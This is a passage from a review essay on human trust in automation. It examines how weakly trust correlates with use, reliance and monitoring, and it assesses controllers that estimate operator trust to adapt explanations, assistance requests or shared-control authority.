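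The 25 correlations of trust with use or following advice range from −.23 to .71 and average .15. Squaring that average shows that trust accounts for about 2 percent of the differences between people in how much they depend on automation.

Patton calls .15 a weighted average, but it is the plain average of the 25 values. (The dissertation's discussion gives .13.) Weighting each value by its listed sample size gives .16, but some of those sizes are wrong. Patton lists 360 people for each of two groups in Chien and colleagues' drone experiment, but each group had 90 students. Three more of the values describe one of those groups again, split by country. Correcting the sizes and counting each group once raises the average to about .19, which is still weak and corresponds to less than 4 percent of the variation in use. The results also differ across studies somewhat more than chance would usually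 produce (p ≈ .02), so the average probably combines situations where trust matters more with others where it matters less.

### Switching automation on and following its advice

Only six of the 25 correlations concern use, meaning that people chose whether to have the automation do the work:

| Study | People | Correlation of trust with use |
|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray, milk plant | 6 | .71 |
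| Muir and Moray, milk plant | 6 | −.16 |
| Lee and Moray, milk plant | 18 | −.17, −.18 and −.23 |
| Tenhundfeld and colleagues, automated parking | 23 | .47 |

These six values average .07, or .04 when weighted by the number of people. The other 19, which concern following advice, average .17. We can't tell from the table whether trust is more closely related to use or to following advice, because the average for use depends heavily on a few values. Lee and Moray's three values all come from the same 18 people, perhaps one value for each of the plant's three automatic controllers. Counting those people once raises the weighted average for use from .04 to .20, and leaving out the parking study lowers it to about zero. With so little data, the 95% interval runs from roughly −.1 to .5.

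Drzakowski's baggage-screening experiment, which isn't in Patton's table, is a much larger test of use. Among its 253 students, those who trusted the automatic screener more used it significantly more, so it's unlikely that trust and use are entirely unrelated. But the link could still be weak, because with 253 people a simple correlation of only about .12 is statistically significant. Ranes and colleagues' null result with 17 Army aviators is also compatible with a weak link.

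The average for following advice has a different weakness. It combines two behaviours that may relate to trust in opposite ways. Davenport and Bustamante, and the X-ray study of cabin baggage, reported compliance (agreeing with an alarm) separately from reliance (agreeing when the aid finds nothing). In these two studies, trust correlated with reliance at .16 on average and with compliance at about −.1. A screener who is inclined to pass bags will score high on reliance and low on compliance whatever the aid advises, so if such people also report slightly more trust, the two correlations will have opposite signs. Averaging them gives a figure near zero that describes neither behaviour. Patton notes that Wiczorek and Meyer reported their significant correlation with reliance (.31) but gave no figure for the nonsignificant one with compliance, an omission that may have raised the overall average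 a little.

### Monitoring

Trust seems to be more closely related to how much people check on automation. Patton found four correlations between trust and monitoring, averaging −.14. One of them, .35, came from an experiment in which people clicked to reveal extra information before accepting or rejecting the automation's suggestion. Patton leaves this value out, arguing that clicking and working through new information takes much more effort than a glance. The remaining three average −.31, which means trust accounts for almost 10 percent of the variation in monitoring.

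On this basis, Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence is thin, though, because the three values come from only 41 people, and two of the values come from the same 35 drivers, studied by Hergeth and colleagues. Counting each person once gives a correlation of −.28, with a 95% interval from about −.55 to .04.

*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. The researchers, from NASA and Old Dominion University, pooled three of their own experiments. They used Lee and See's distinction between three grounds for trust: performance (how well the automation does its job), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). People with more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less often. Trust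 based on process or purpose showed no such relation. This makes sense, since knowing what a warning system is for doesn't help an operator judge whether it will catch the next fault.

The link also appears over time. Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, had 75 people do a tracking task while monitoring a second task with the help of a warning system that was right 70 percent of the time. Over three sessions, performance-based trust rose and people looked less at the monitored task. But they may have looked less because they were bored or had learned with practice how seldom they needed to look, rather than because they trusted the system more.

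Drzakowski instead found that trust increased monitoring. This is probably because only people who used the automatic screener had anything to monitor. When people are free to leave automation off, trust can increase total checking by increasing use, even if it makes each user check less.

### Why people's averages can hide a strong relation

Almost all of these figures come from comparing different people, whereas the original claim is about changes within one person. The relation between trust and use can even be positive across people and negative within a person, or the reverse.

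Suppose three operators work with the same controller for two weeks, and it performs better in the second week. They rate their trust in it from 1 to 10.

| Operator | Trust, week 1 | Use, week 1 (%) | Trust, week 2 | Use, week 2 (%) | Average trust | Average use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 3 | 60 | 5 | 80 | 4 | 70 |
| Tom | 5 | 40 | 7 | 60 | 6 | 50 |
| Yusuf | 7 | 20 | 9 | 40 | 8 | 30 |

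Each operator's trust rises by 2 points and each operator's use rises by 20 percentage points, so trust and use correlate at +1 within each person. Yet Yusuf trusts the controller most and uses it least, and the three operators' average trust and average use correlate at −1. If a researcher correlates all six pairs of trust and use values without accounting for which operator they came from, the result is −.45.

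Self-confidence can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose that all three follow the rule

Use = 50 + 10 × (Trust − Self-confidence)

and that Marta rates her own skill at 2, Tom at 6 and Yusuf at 10. The rule then gives every figure for use in the table. Yusuf is an expert who thinks well of the controller and even better of himself, while Marta has doubts about the controller but more about her own skill.

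Something similar may have happened in Lee and Moray's milk plant. Trust and use were slightly negatively correlated across people, while a model that followed operators over time accounted for much of their use, although past use and individual bias may account for a large part of that result. Trust and use can also be related across people but not within them. Operators who always choose the same mode, as several of Jieun Lee's students did, show no within-person relation, even if those who always choose automatic are the most trusting.

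Very few studies have measured the within-person relation properly. Ebinger and colleagues' drivers trusted the car less and took over more on the risky drive, which fits a within-person relation, but the car's swerves could explain both changes. In Jieun Lee's first replication, operators' use of the automation barely changed when a faulty display lowered their trust. The example of the three operators therefore shows that the original claim could be true despite the weak average correlation, but it isn't evidence for the claim.

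Averaging can also make the link between trust and use look much stronger than it is. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people made decisions with advice from an AI system and rated their trust in the system after each decision. The researchers grouped the decisions by the person's latest trust rating and calculated how often people accepted the advice in each group. Trust and acceptance correlated across these groups at .80 to .95, depending on the task.

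These figures are not comparable with Patton's .15. Suppose trust ratings from 1 to 10 are equally common, and people accept advice 33 percent of the time at a rating of 1 and 3 percentage points more often with each additional point, up to 60 percent at 10. Across the ten groups the correlation is 1, because the acceptance rates lie on a straight line. Across individual decisions, which are all either yes or no, it is about .17. Grouping averages out other influences on the decision, so the group correlation shows how regular the effect of trust is, not how large. A strength of the study that many others lack is that the trust rating always came before the decision.

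### Other reasons for a weak correlation

Measurement may be part of the problem. A correlation can't be high if one of the measures changes randomly from one occasion to the next, and the number of times a driver takes over seems to do so. Ebinger and colleagues did not publish the correlation between a driver's take-overs on the low-risk and high-risk drives, but it follows approximately from their other figures. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations on the two drives, and s_d is that of each driver's change between them, then

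s_d² = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

where r is the correlation between the drives. The published test result implies an s_d of about 2.37 take-overs. The standard deviations are 1.25 and 2.01, and solving for r gives a value close to zero. Knowing how often someone took over on the first drive would hardly have helped to predict how often they took over on the second. The same calculation gives .42 for trust and .76 for the share of time spent looking at the video.

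This could explain why trust is more closely related to monitoring than to use. Where people look is a fairly stable habit, whereas a few take-overs in 15 minutes may depend mostly on chance and on what the car happens to do. (The two drives were very different, so the stability of all three measures would probably be higher across similar ones.)

The standard formula for the effect of unstable measures is

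observed correlation = true correlation × √(stability of trust × stability of use)

where a perfectly stable measure scores 1. If trust has a stability of 0.8 and use of 0.3, a true correlation of .30 will appear as .15. Recording use for hours instead of minutes would therefore probably raise the correlations, and it would cost researchers little.

A narrow range of trust also lowers correlations. In Chiou and colleagues' robot experiment, nearly everyone rated their trust close to the top of the scale, so there were hardly any distrustful people to compare with the rest. If trust and use correlate at .50 among people with widely varying trust, the correlation will be about .28 in a group whose trust varies half as much. It would fall to .15 if trust varied only about a quarter as much. Some laboratory samples may be that uniform, but it is unlikely that most are.

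Trust can affect use only if people also have a real choice. When Jieun Lee encouraged drivers to keep the automation on, none tried to switch it off, so their trust could not affect whether they used it. Patton cites a 2015 review in which Hoff and Bashir argue that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide and when they can't tell how much the automation is helping them.

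Self-confidence accounts for some of the remaining differences, but in Patton's third experiment, trust minus self-confidence explained only about 10 percent of the variation in use.

Workload seems a promising explanation because a busy operator may hand over a task to a machine they distrust. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how a harder task can move trust and dependence in opposite directions. The operator finds the task difficult and depends more on the aid, even to the point of accepting its advice when they could judge better alone. Meanwhile the aid, which also finds the task difficult, makes more errors that the operator can see, and these lower trust. (In this account the lost trust then reduces dependence, so the net effect could go either way.)

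Too few studies have measured trust and dependence under different workloads to show how much of the weak average correlation workload explains. Patton found four and discarded one in which the change in workload affected neither performance nor how hard people felt they were working. In one of the other three, higher workload went with more trust and compliance but less reliance. In another, trust and reliance stayed the same, but people looked less at the automated task. In the third, trust fell and people also looked less. Workload can evidently change how people use automation without a matching change in trust.

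Many researchers, including Patton, asked about trust only after people had made their choices. But late ratings are a poor explanation for the many small correlations, because they could strengthen a correlation as easily as weaken it.

### Whether reliability changes behaviour through trust

Experiments that change how reliable the automation is avoid some of these problems, because the change affects everyone. Patton found six that measured both trust and dependence, and both rose with reliability in all of them. In the later review, Patton and Wickens found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. If a more reliable aid raised trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale, for example, the share of cases in which people depended on it would be expected to rise by only about 10 percentage points. The comparison treats a point of trust as equivalent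 to a percentage point of behaviour, which is hard to justify, but it suggests that when a machine improves, people's opinion of it changes more than their behaviour does.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found the reverse. Eighty people recruited online judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, which were split 51 to 49. They answered, saw the automation's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 images, the automation's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent for half of the participants and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the other half. Participants rated their trust 31 times, once after practice and then after every ten images.

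Trust stayed about the same in both groups. Dependence, measured as how often people switched to the automation's answer when it differed from their own, rose by about 2 percentage points per block in one group and fell by about 3 in the other. Neither trend was clearly significant on its own, but the difference between the groups was significant (p < .001).

People's doubts about their own answers may explain how they could respond to a change in reliability that didn't affect their trust. For example, a person who gets 70 percent of the images right without help will be wrong every time they disagree with automation that is always right. When the automation is right half of the time, the person will be wrong in only 30 percent of the disagreements. If people tend to feel less sure when they are wrong, they will switch more often with the better automation, without having formed any opinion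 of it.

Holland and colleagues suspect that people needed feedback on their answers to judge themselves and the automation accurately. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which people got this feedback immediately. Their performance followed the changes in reliability, but their trust still did not. The lack of feedback therefore can't be the whole explanation, although this experiment measured how well people performed with the automation, which is only an indirect sign of how much they depended on it.

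When a system's reliability changes both trust and behaviour, the change in trust may or may not cause the change in behaviour. Hussein and colleagues' analysis of drone swarms supported the idea that reliability affects behaviour through trust, and Eric Chancey and colleagues have tested it most carefully, with warning systems. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2015), 44 people flew a simulated aircraft while a system that was right 90 or 60 percent of the time alerted them to problems in a second task. The researchers asked about trust halfway through the session, before the behaviour they wanted to explain. Several earlier studies that also measured trust before behaviour had not found that the machine's characteristics affected people's responses through trust.

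This time, trust explained part of the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but none of its effect on how fast they reacted. Trust also did not explain any effect of error type (false alarms or missed problems) on either response. In a thesis on the same experiment, Chancey concluded that other variables might predict responses better and cautioned against assuming that trust is the main link.

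Chancey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust should matter only when the operator faces an obvious choice and there is some risk. An alarm presents an obvious choice because the operator has to respond to it or ignore it. When the system stays silent, the operator may carry on without deciding anything. False alarms, but not missed problems, should therefore affect behaviour through trust.

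Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, tested this with 88 people, half of them in a high-risk condition. The results were mostly as expected. The false alarm rate affected compliance through trust, but only under high risk, and the miss rate had no effect through trust. Less expectedly, the false alarm rate also affected reliance through trust under high risk. Low risk could therefore be another reason for weak correlations, since most laboratory participants lose little or nothing by depending on a bad machine.

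The details are less convincing than the general pattern. Chancey separately measured trust based on performance, process and purpose. Trust based on purpose linked false alarms to compliance, and trust based on process linked them to reliance. With three kinds of trust, two behaviours and two levels of risk, there were at least a dozen possible links, and nobody would have predicted the ones that were found. As in Hussein and colleagues' study, the experimenters controlled the machine's errors but not people's trust, so noticing the errors could have changed both trust and behaviour. Asking about trust halfway through the session doesn't rule this out. A link through trust can be real but weak, so these results don't conflict with the low average correlation.

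### Why use cannot stand in for trust

Researchers who treat use as a measure of trust gain a record that a computer can log continuously without interrupting anyone. How badly this works is easy to see if we take two people at random and guess that the one who uses the automation more also trusts it more. If trust and use each follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the guess is right is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

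with the angle in radians. For Patton's average of .15, this is 55 percent, barely better than tossing a coin. Monitoring does slightly better, with a correlation of −.31 giving 60 percent. Even Muir and Moray's .71 would give only 75 percent.

An operator may also ignore a machine for good reasons that have little to do with distrust. A pilot may leave an alarm unanswered because checking it would take attention from flying, and most such alarms have been false. If flying became easier, the same pilot might check every alarm without changing their opinion of the system.

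Patton allows one exception, for experiments that change the automation's reliability. If dependence also changes, it may be safe to assume that trust has changed in the same direction, though not to infer how much. This assumption failed in Holland and colleagues' experiment, where dependence followed reliability but trust didn't change.

Monitoring can also mislead when it is used as a substitute for measuring trust. In the workload study where trust fell, people looked at the automation less, presumably because they were too busy. A researcher who inferred trust from their eye movements would have wrongly concluded that trust had risen.

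The same confusion appears in research on generative AI. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure how competently people use such systems, recommends scoring trust, reliance and dependency separately. It describes a three-question version of the twelve-item trust checklist. Scores on this version changed with a system's trustworthiness and predicted people's intention to rely on it. Because three questions take only a few seconds to answer, researchers have much less practical reason to infer trust from behaviour. But people who intend to rely on a system may not actually use it, and trust and intention were measured in the same questionnaire.

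Patton argues for measuring trust separately from use because trust affects what the work is like. Two operators may both leave the automation on for a whole shift because they have too much else to do, so their logs of use would be identical. But if only one of them trusts it, that operator gives full attention to the other tasks, while the second keeps looking back at the automation, finds the shift more stressful and may do the other tasks worse.

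## Designing shared control for appropriate use

If every operator trusted the automation completely, disuse would end but misuse would become common. Lee and See therefore advise designing for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) traces this idea to earlier work by Muir, who wanted designers to make a machine's trustworthiness easier to see and to help operators decide which functions to hand over.

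*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) states that the goal is for people to recognise when a system is reliable and when it isn't, and to adapt how much they depend on it. Raising or lowering their average trust doesn't achieve this.

### What appropriate use looks like

Time spent in automatic mode doesn't measure whether operators used automation appropriately. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers ships supervised from shore, describes a better score that sorts operators' responses into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. A hit is using automation that would succeed, and a miss, or disuse, is rejecting it. A false alarm, or misuse, is using automation that would fail, and a correct rejection is rejecting it.

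Suppose a controller would succeed in 80 of 100 cases and fail in the other 20, and three operators decide case by case whether to use it:

| Operator | Uses it when it would succeed (of 80) | Uses it when it would fail (of 20) | Total use (%) | Appropriate choices (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 60 | 15 | 75 | 65 |
| Clara | 70 | 5 | 75 | 85 |

Ben and Clara use the controller equally often, but Ben's choices have nothing to do with whether it will succeed. If greater trust made both of them use it all the time, Ben's score would rise from 65 to 80 and Clara's would fall from 85 to 80.

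Clara can do this only if her trust has good resolution, meaning that she trusts the automation much more where it works well than where it works poorly. A driver might rate their trust in a lane-keeping system 7 out of 10 on motorways, where it almost never fails, and 6 on country roads, where it often does. Those ratings may be about right on average, but they do little to help the driver decide where to use the system.

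Trust also needs to be specific. With high functional specificity, a driver can distrust the steering automation and still trust the cruise control. With high temporal specificity, trust falls when fog comes down and returns when it clears. Lee and See compare low temporal specificity to a time delay, which can make reliance unstable. The driver may still distrust the car on a clear road because of fog an hour earlier, then regain trust just before the next fog bank arrives.

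### Showing the limits

Lee and See's design advice is mostly about giving operators the information they need to make these distinctions. They recommend that designers show the automation's past performance and how it depended on the situation, reveal the intermediate results of its calculations in a form operators can understand, and explain what the automation is for. They also recommend that training cover how reliable it is and which situations cause trouble.

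A simpler controller may sometimes be better than a more capable one because operators can foresee more of its failures. Suppose a complex controller fails in 5 of 100 cases and operators foresee one of those failures, while a simple one fails in 10 and operators foresee eight. If operators take over whenever they foresee a failure, four failures will remain with the complex controller and two with the simple one.

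*Multimodal interface and reliability displays* describes a display that shows how close a partially automated car is to the limits of its automation. A medium-sized yellow cloud appears among the instruments when the automation is getting closer to its limits but is not expected to reach them. A large red cloud means it will reach them soon. A pop-up message shows the cause, such as a bend in the road, and what the driver should do. The display covers both lane centring and adaptive cruise control, so it could help drivers judge which function is nearing its limits and when.

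Some evidence suggests that displays of reliability affect decisions. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, the brightness of each source of information indicated how reliable it was, and people gave more weight to the reliable sources. But a display can also raise trust for bad reasons. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

### Varying how much the machine explains

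Some engineers want the machine to estimate the operator's trust and respond to it. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a robot that changes how much it explains. In their online simulation, people searched 15 buildings per mission, some with gunmen inside. The robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70 percent of the time. People then chose which to wear. Light armour took 3 seconds and heavy armour took 7, but wearing light armour in a building with gunmen added another 20 seconds.

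The robot's explanations had three levels of detail. At the low level, it reported only whether it had found gunmen and which armour to wear. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had detected. The high level also added seven thermal images that people could examine.

The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions when some relevant information is hidden. The hidden states are the person's trust and workload, each either high or low. The inputs are the recommendation, whether the previous recommendation was right, and the level of explanation. The controller can choose only the level of explanation. The observations are whether the person follows the recommendation and how long they take to answer.

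Akash and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from the choices of 196 people. In the fitted model, a person with high trust follows the recommendation 97.9 percent of the time, and a person with low trust rejects it 99.7 percent of the time. Answering in under about 1.2 seconds suggests low workload.

The controller updates its estimates after every answer. If it puts the probability of high trust at 87 percent and the person then rejects the recommendation, the new probability is

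(0.87 × 0.021) / (0.87 × 0.021 + 0.13 × 0.997) ≈ 0.12

so a single rejection is enough to change the estimate from high trust to low.

The controller then picks the level of explanation with the best expected reward over the coming buildings. The reward is a weighted sum of lost time:

Reward = −ζ × (seconds lost through the choice of armour) − (1 − ζ) × (seconds taken to answer)

When ζ is 0.50, the controller never shows the thermal images, because they take too long to study. When ζ is 0.91 or 0.95, it shows them when trust is probably very high, so that people check the advice before they accept it. More explanation can therefore reduce trust.

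Akash and colleagues tested these controllers with 100 people in one experiment and 97 in another. Among the fixed levels of explanation, people made the best decisions and answered most slowly with the high level. The controllers' results fell between those of fixed high and fixed low explanation on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, people made better decisions than with fixed medium explanation but answered more slowly.

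This lets a designer trade accuracy against speed, but it doesn't show that estimating trust helped. A robot that chose between high and low explanation at random would probably also fall between the two in accuracy and speed. A fairer test would compare the controller with random switching that produced the same average answering time.

### Predicting when a robot should ask for help

Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, used estimated trust to decide when a robot should ask its supervisor for help. Eleven students watched a simulated robot fetch items from grocery shelves while they kept a mouse cursor inside a moving ball on another screen. Working alone, the robot succeeded with 96 percent of easy items and 75 percent of hard ones, which had an obstacle in the way. For each item, the robot could try alone or ask the student to fetch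 it with a joystick, and the student could interrupt an attempt and take over.

The students rated their trust after every item, and the researchers fitted this formula:

Trust(t + 1) = 0.92 × Trust(t) + effect of what happened + noise

| What happened | Effect, easy item | Effect, hard item |
|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeded | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| The robot failed | −0.38 | −0.43 |
| The robot asked for help | 0.26 | 0.52 |
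| The student interrupted | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can repair trust, but in their formula the repair is very small, and asking mainly stops trust from falling further. A student whose trust is 7 drops to 6.01 when the robot fails with a hard item. Trust then rises to 6.05 if the robot asks for help with the next hard item, or to 6.31 if it succeeds alone.

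A second formula gives the probability that the student will let the robot attempt a hard item:

1 / (1 + e^−(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7))

Engagement runs from 0 to 10 and represents how absorbed the student is in the tracking task, judged by how well they do it.

The scoring gives 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, −4 if it fails, 1 if it asks for help and 0 if the student interrupts. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard item is therefore worth an average of

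0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points

If the robot considers only the current item and ignores the tracking task, it should try alone only when the probability that the operator will let it is above 1 / 1.25, or 80 percent. At an engagement of 8, this requires trust of at least 4.4. At an engagement of 5, it would require trust above 10, the top of the scale, so the robot should always ask for help. The real controller plans five items ahead and behaves similarly. It never asks for help with easy items. With hard items, it always asks when engagement is below 5 and otherwise asks only when trust is low.

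Five new participants worked with this controller and with a robot that always tried alone. Their median score was 65.75 points with the controller and 57 without it, and they interrupted the robot 16 times in total with the controller and 23 times without it. The results are promising but weak. Most participants did better with the controller, but even if all five had, chance alone would make all five do better in the same condition about 6 percent of the time. The robot with the controller also made fewer attempts that people could interrupt, because it sometimes asked for help instead. A robot that asked for help with a fixed share of hard items might have done just as well without estimating trust.

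### Giving authority to operators the machine can follow

*Trust Adaptation Leads to Lower Control Effort in Shared Control* (Broad, Schultz and colleagues, 2016) had the machine rate the operator instead of the reverse. "Trust" here is a number from 0.1 to 1 that measures how well an automatic controller can follow an operator's commands. Operators used a joystick to draw a path through a maze for a load hanging from a simulated crane. The controller moved the crane so that the load followed the path about a second later, with as little swinging as possible.

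After each maze, the system compares the path the operator drew with the path the load took, using a measure called the Fréchet distance. Imagine a person walking along one path and a dog along the other, with neither allowed to turn back. The Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both reach the end. A large distance is supposed to lower the operator's trust score. (The published update formula adds a learning rate times a probability, so with a positive learning rate it could only raise the score.)

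The score determines how much of the operator's command gets through:

Speed carried out = trust × speed requested

Filter limit = 0.1 + 2.9 × trust³ hertz

The filter weakens movements that are faster than its limit. With a score of 1, the operator has full speed and a limit of 3 hertz, or three back-and-forth movements a second. A score of 0.5 halves the speed and lowers the limit to 0.46 hertz, or about one back-and-forth movement every two seconds.

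Broad and colleagues analysed data from 20 people. For half of them, the score changed after every maze; for the others, it stayed fixed after some initial trials. In the hardest mazes, the controller needed significantly less effort to follow people whose scores kept changing. The difference was not significant in the easy and medium mazes.

Broad and colleagues infer that the person and the machine worked against each other less. But they measured performance only by the controller's effort, and slower commands take less effort to follow. They acknowledge that the filtering can make a task take longer. Slowing people down can't be the whole explanation, because seven of the ten people with changing scores finished with a higher score than they started with. People completed an average of only 11.7 of the 15 test mazes, so it would be useful to know whether the changing score helped them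 finish more.

This design doesn't depend on guessing the operator's attitude, but it could affect it. An operator who finds that the crane has started to move at half speed may well trust it less.

### Whether these controllers need to know about trust

A person may reject a controller's help because they distrust it, have time to spare, or are more skilled than it is. The controller can't identify the reason from the rejection alone. Increasing the person's trust would help only if they distrust the controller without good reason.

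The armour experiment is a good example. Suppose the robot recommends light armour without showing the images. Because it is wrong 30 percent of the time, following its advice costs an average of

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

while heavy armour always costs 7. When the robot recommends heavy armour, that is clearly the better choice too. A sensible person without further information would therefore wear heavy armour every time, and light armour would be worth the risk only if the robot were right at least 80 percent of the time. The controller would record this person as trusting the robot whenever it recommended heavy armour and distrusting it whenever it recommended light, even if their opinion never changed.

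Participants didn't know how often the robot failed, but the fitted model shows signs of this strategy. Whenever the robot recommended heavy armour, participants had a more than 91 percent probability of moving to high trust or staying there. Akash and colleagues call this overtrust, though they also attribute it to caution.

The grocery robot's controller can similarly mistake low skill for low engagement. In the test with five people, it did not use trust ratings and estimated both trust and engagement from interruptions and tracking performance. Someone who is clumsy with a mouse will track the ball badly, so the controller will tend to estimate low engagement and request help more often.

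*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a similar confusion between calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, two different ideas that researchers measure in largely the same way.

Even a perfect estimate of trust might not be very useful, because trust and use are only weakly correlated on average. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's formula, raising trust from 4 to 7 at an engagement of 8.5 increases the probability that a person lets the robot attempt a hard item by only 7 percentage points, from 82 to 89 percent.

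Engineers can reply that a controller only needs to predict when people will take over, without modelling why. The hidden state called "trust" may just be a convenient summary of recent behaviour. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) avoid the word. They use observed interventions to estimate a person's "override propensity", the likelihood that the person will override the machine. They also calculate a threshold for when human intervention is worthwhile. In a drone altitude-control task, their method had a lower cost than always leaving control with the human or always leaving it with the machine.

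This is a good reply when the controller only has to forecast what people will do, but a weaker one when it is meant to change what they do, because the past pattern may not continue. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that they fitted their model to missions with a fixed level of explanation, whereas their controllers sometimes changed the level rapidly from one building to the next.

The harm from misjudging an operator also depends on how the system responds. Jeevanandam and Jain suggest warning highly trusting drivers earlier that they will need to take over. If a driver who seems to trust the car is just saving effort, an early warning does little harm. Reducing a skilled operator's authority because of a wrong estimate could do much more harm.

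Asking people directly about their trust avoids some of this guesswork. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), people supervising a simulated search for survivors reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. Each report changed the trust estimate by at most 5 percentage points, so someone whose trust fell from 80 to 50 percent would have to report at least six decreases. The method is better suited to gradual changes than to the sudden loss of trust after a serious fault.

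### More direct ways to change use

Designers can also change the conditions under which people choose, without estimating anyone's trust.

Making automation **easier to engage** should reduce disuse. If setting it up takes 20 seconds of attention and it then saves 5 seconds a minute, the operator recovers the setup time after four minutes. If setup takes 5 seconds, the operator recovers it after one. The Army aviators' choices fit this idea, since they mostly automated the two tasks that needed continuous attention. So does the behavior of the robot arm users who rarely moved the authority dial from its starting position. But neither study varied the effort needed to engage the automation, so the effect of that effort on use is an inference.

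*Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026) varied the effort of operating a robot arm. Twenty people used a joystick, a touchscreen and one-click supervision, and they had the lowest workload and highest trust with one-click supervision. The researchers assigned the interfaces, so the results don't show which one people would choose. Making automation easier to engage could also increase misuse, because it becomes more convenient to use whether or not it works well.

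**Separate switches for separate functions** would let operators reject one function and keep the rest. People seem able to use such switches sensibly. Faults in one automatic controller did not lower trust in other, independent controllers, and railway signallers disable automatic route setting on one section of track while leaving it on elsewhere. But none of these studies compared separate switches with a single one, so the benefit is again inferred. More switches also mean more settings for operators to lose track of. Distrust may still spread between closely connected functions, as it did from the pump's display to its control in some of the milk plant experiments.

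**Showing performance while the automation is off** helps operators judge the automation without using it. A pump controller, for example, could display the flow rate it would choose while the operator runs the pump by hand. Gao and Lee's simulation suggests that this would bring operators back to the automation sooner after a repair. However, the display would show only the controller's intended setting, not whether the pump would have delivered it in automatic mode. For AI agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes testing whether measured reliability calibrates people's trust better than the agent's own statements of confidence.

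Prompts can remind a busy operator that help is available, but it is hard to know when to give them. A prompt triggered by a drop in performance comes after some of the damage is done, while an earlier one will more often interrupt someone who is coping well. The aviators' experiment tested only the first kind, so the best timing is unknown. It also gave only weak evidence that people leave automation on longer when they start it unprompted.

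**Practice by hand** has the best experimental support, although the evidence is more about how well operators monitor automation than how much they use it. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, people steered and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. One group took over the engine monitoring for 10 minutes and was substantially better afterwards at noticing when the automation failed. Practice may increase or decrease use. In Patton's warehouse experiment, people who first did the task by hand chose the automatic alerts more often. But an operator who becomes more skilled may become more self-confident and use the automation less, which is appropriate only if the confidence is justified.

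Designers can also take away some of operators' choice about when to use automation. Lee and See would give automation final authority over certain decisions too urgent for a person to make. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests fully delegating tasks that an AI agent does consistently and safely, and adding human checkpoints where it is unpredictable, but treats this as an open research question. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) proposes assigning tasks partly by how much team members trust one another, but explores the idea only in a computer simulation.

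### Appropriate use in recent experiments

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 recorded operators' use of automation in enough detail to assess whether it was appropriate, but most could detect only one kind of mistake. In Jeevanandam and Jain's simulator drive, the automation never failed, so a driver who switched it on and stopped paying attention would have made no inappropriate choice. In George and colleagues' steering experiment, the car headed for a motorcycle in every trial with automation, so a driver who always steered against the automation would have been right each time.

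Ebinger and colleagues came closer, because their car drove well most of the time and swerved occasionally. Take-overs during the swerves were probably appropriate, while any during steady driving were probably disuse. Matching each take-over to what the car was doing would show how many of each there were.

People could make both kinds of mistake in the experiment in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, because the automation's reliability varied between 50 and 100 percent in steps of 10 points. Their performance followed these changes, as it would if they used the automation appropriately, but it could also do so without any change in their behaviour. Suppose someone is right 70 percent of the time alone and takes the automation's answer on a random half of the trials. That person's accuracy will rise from 60 to 85 percent as reliability rises from 50 to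 100 percent. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to count how often people accept the automation's answer when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong.
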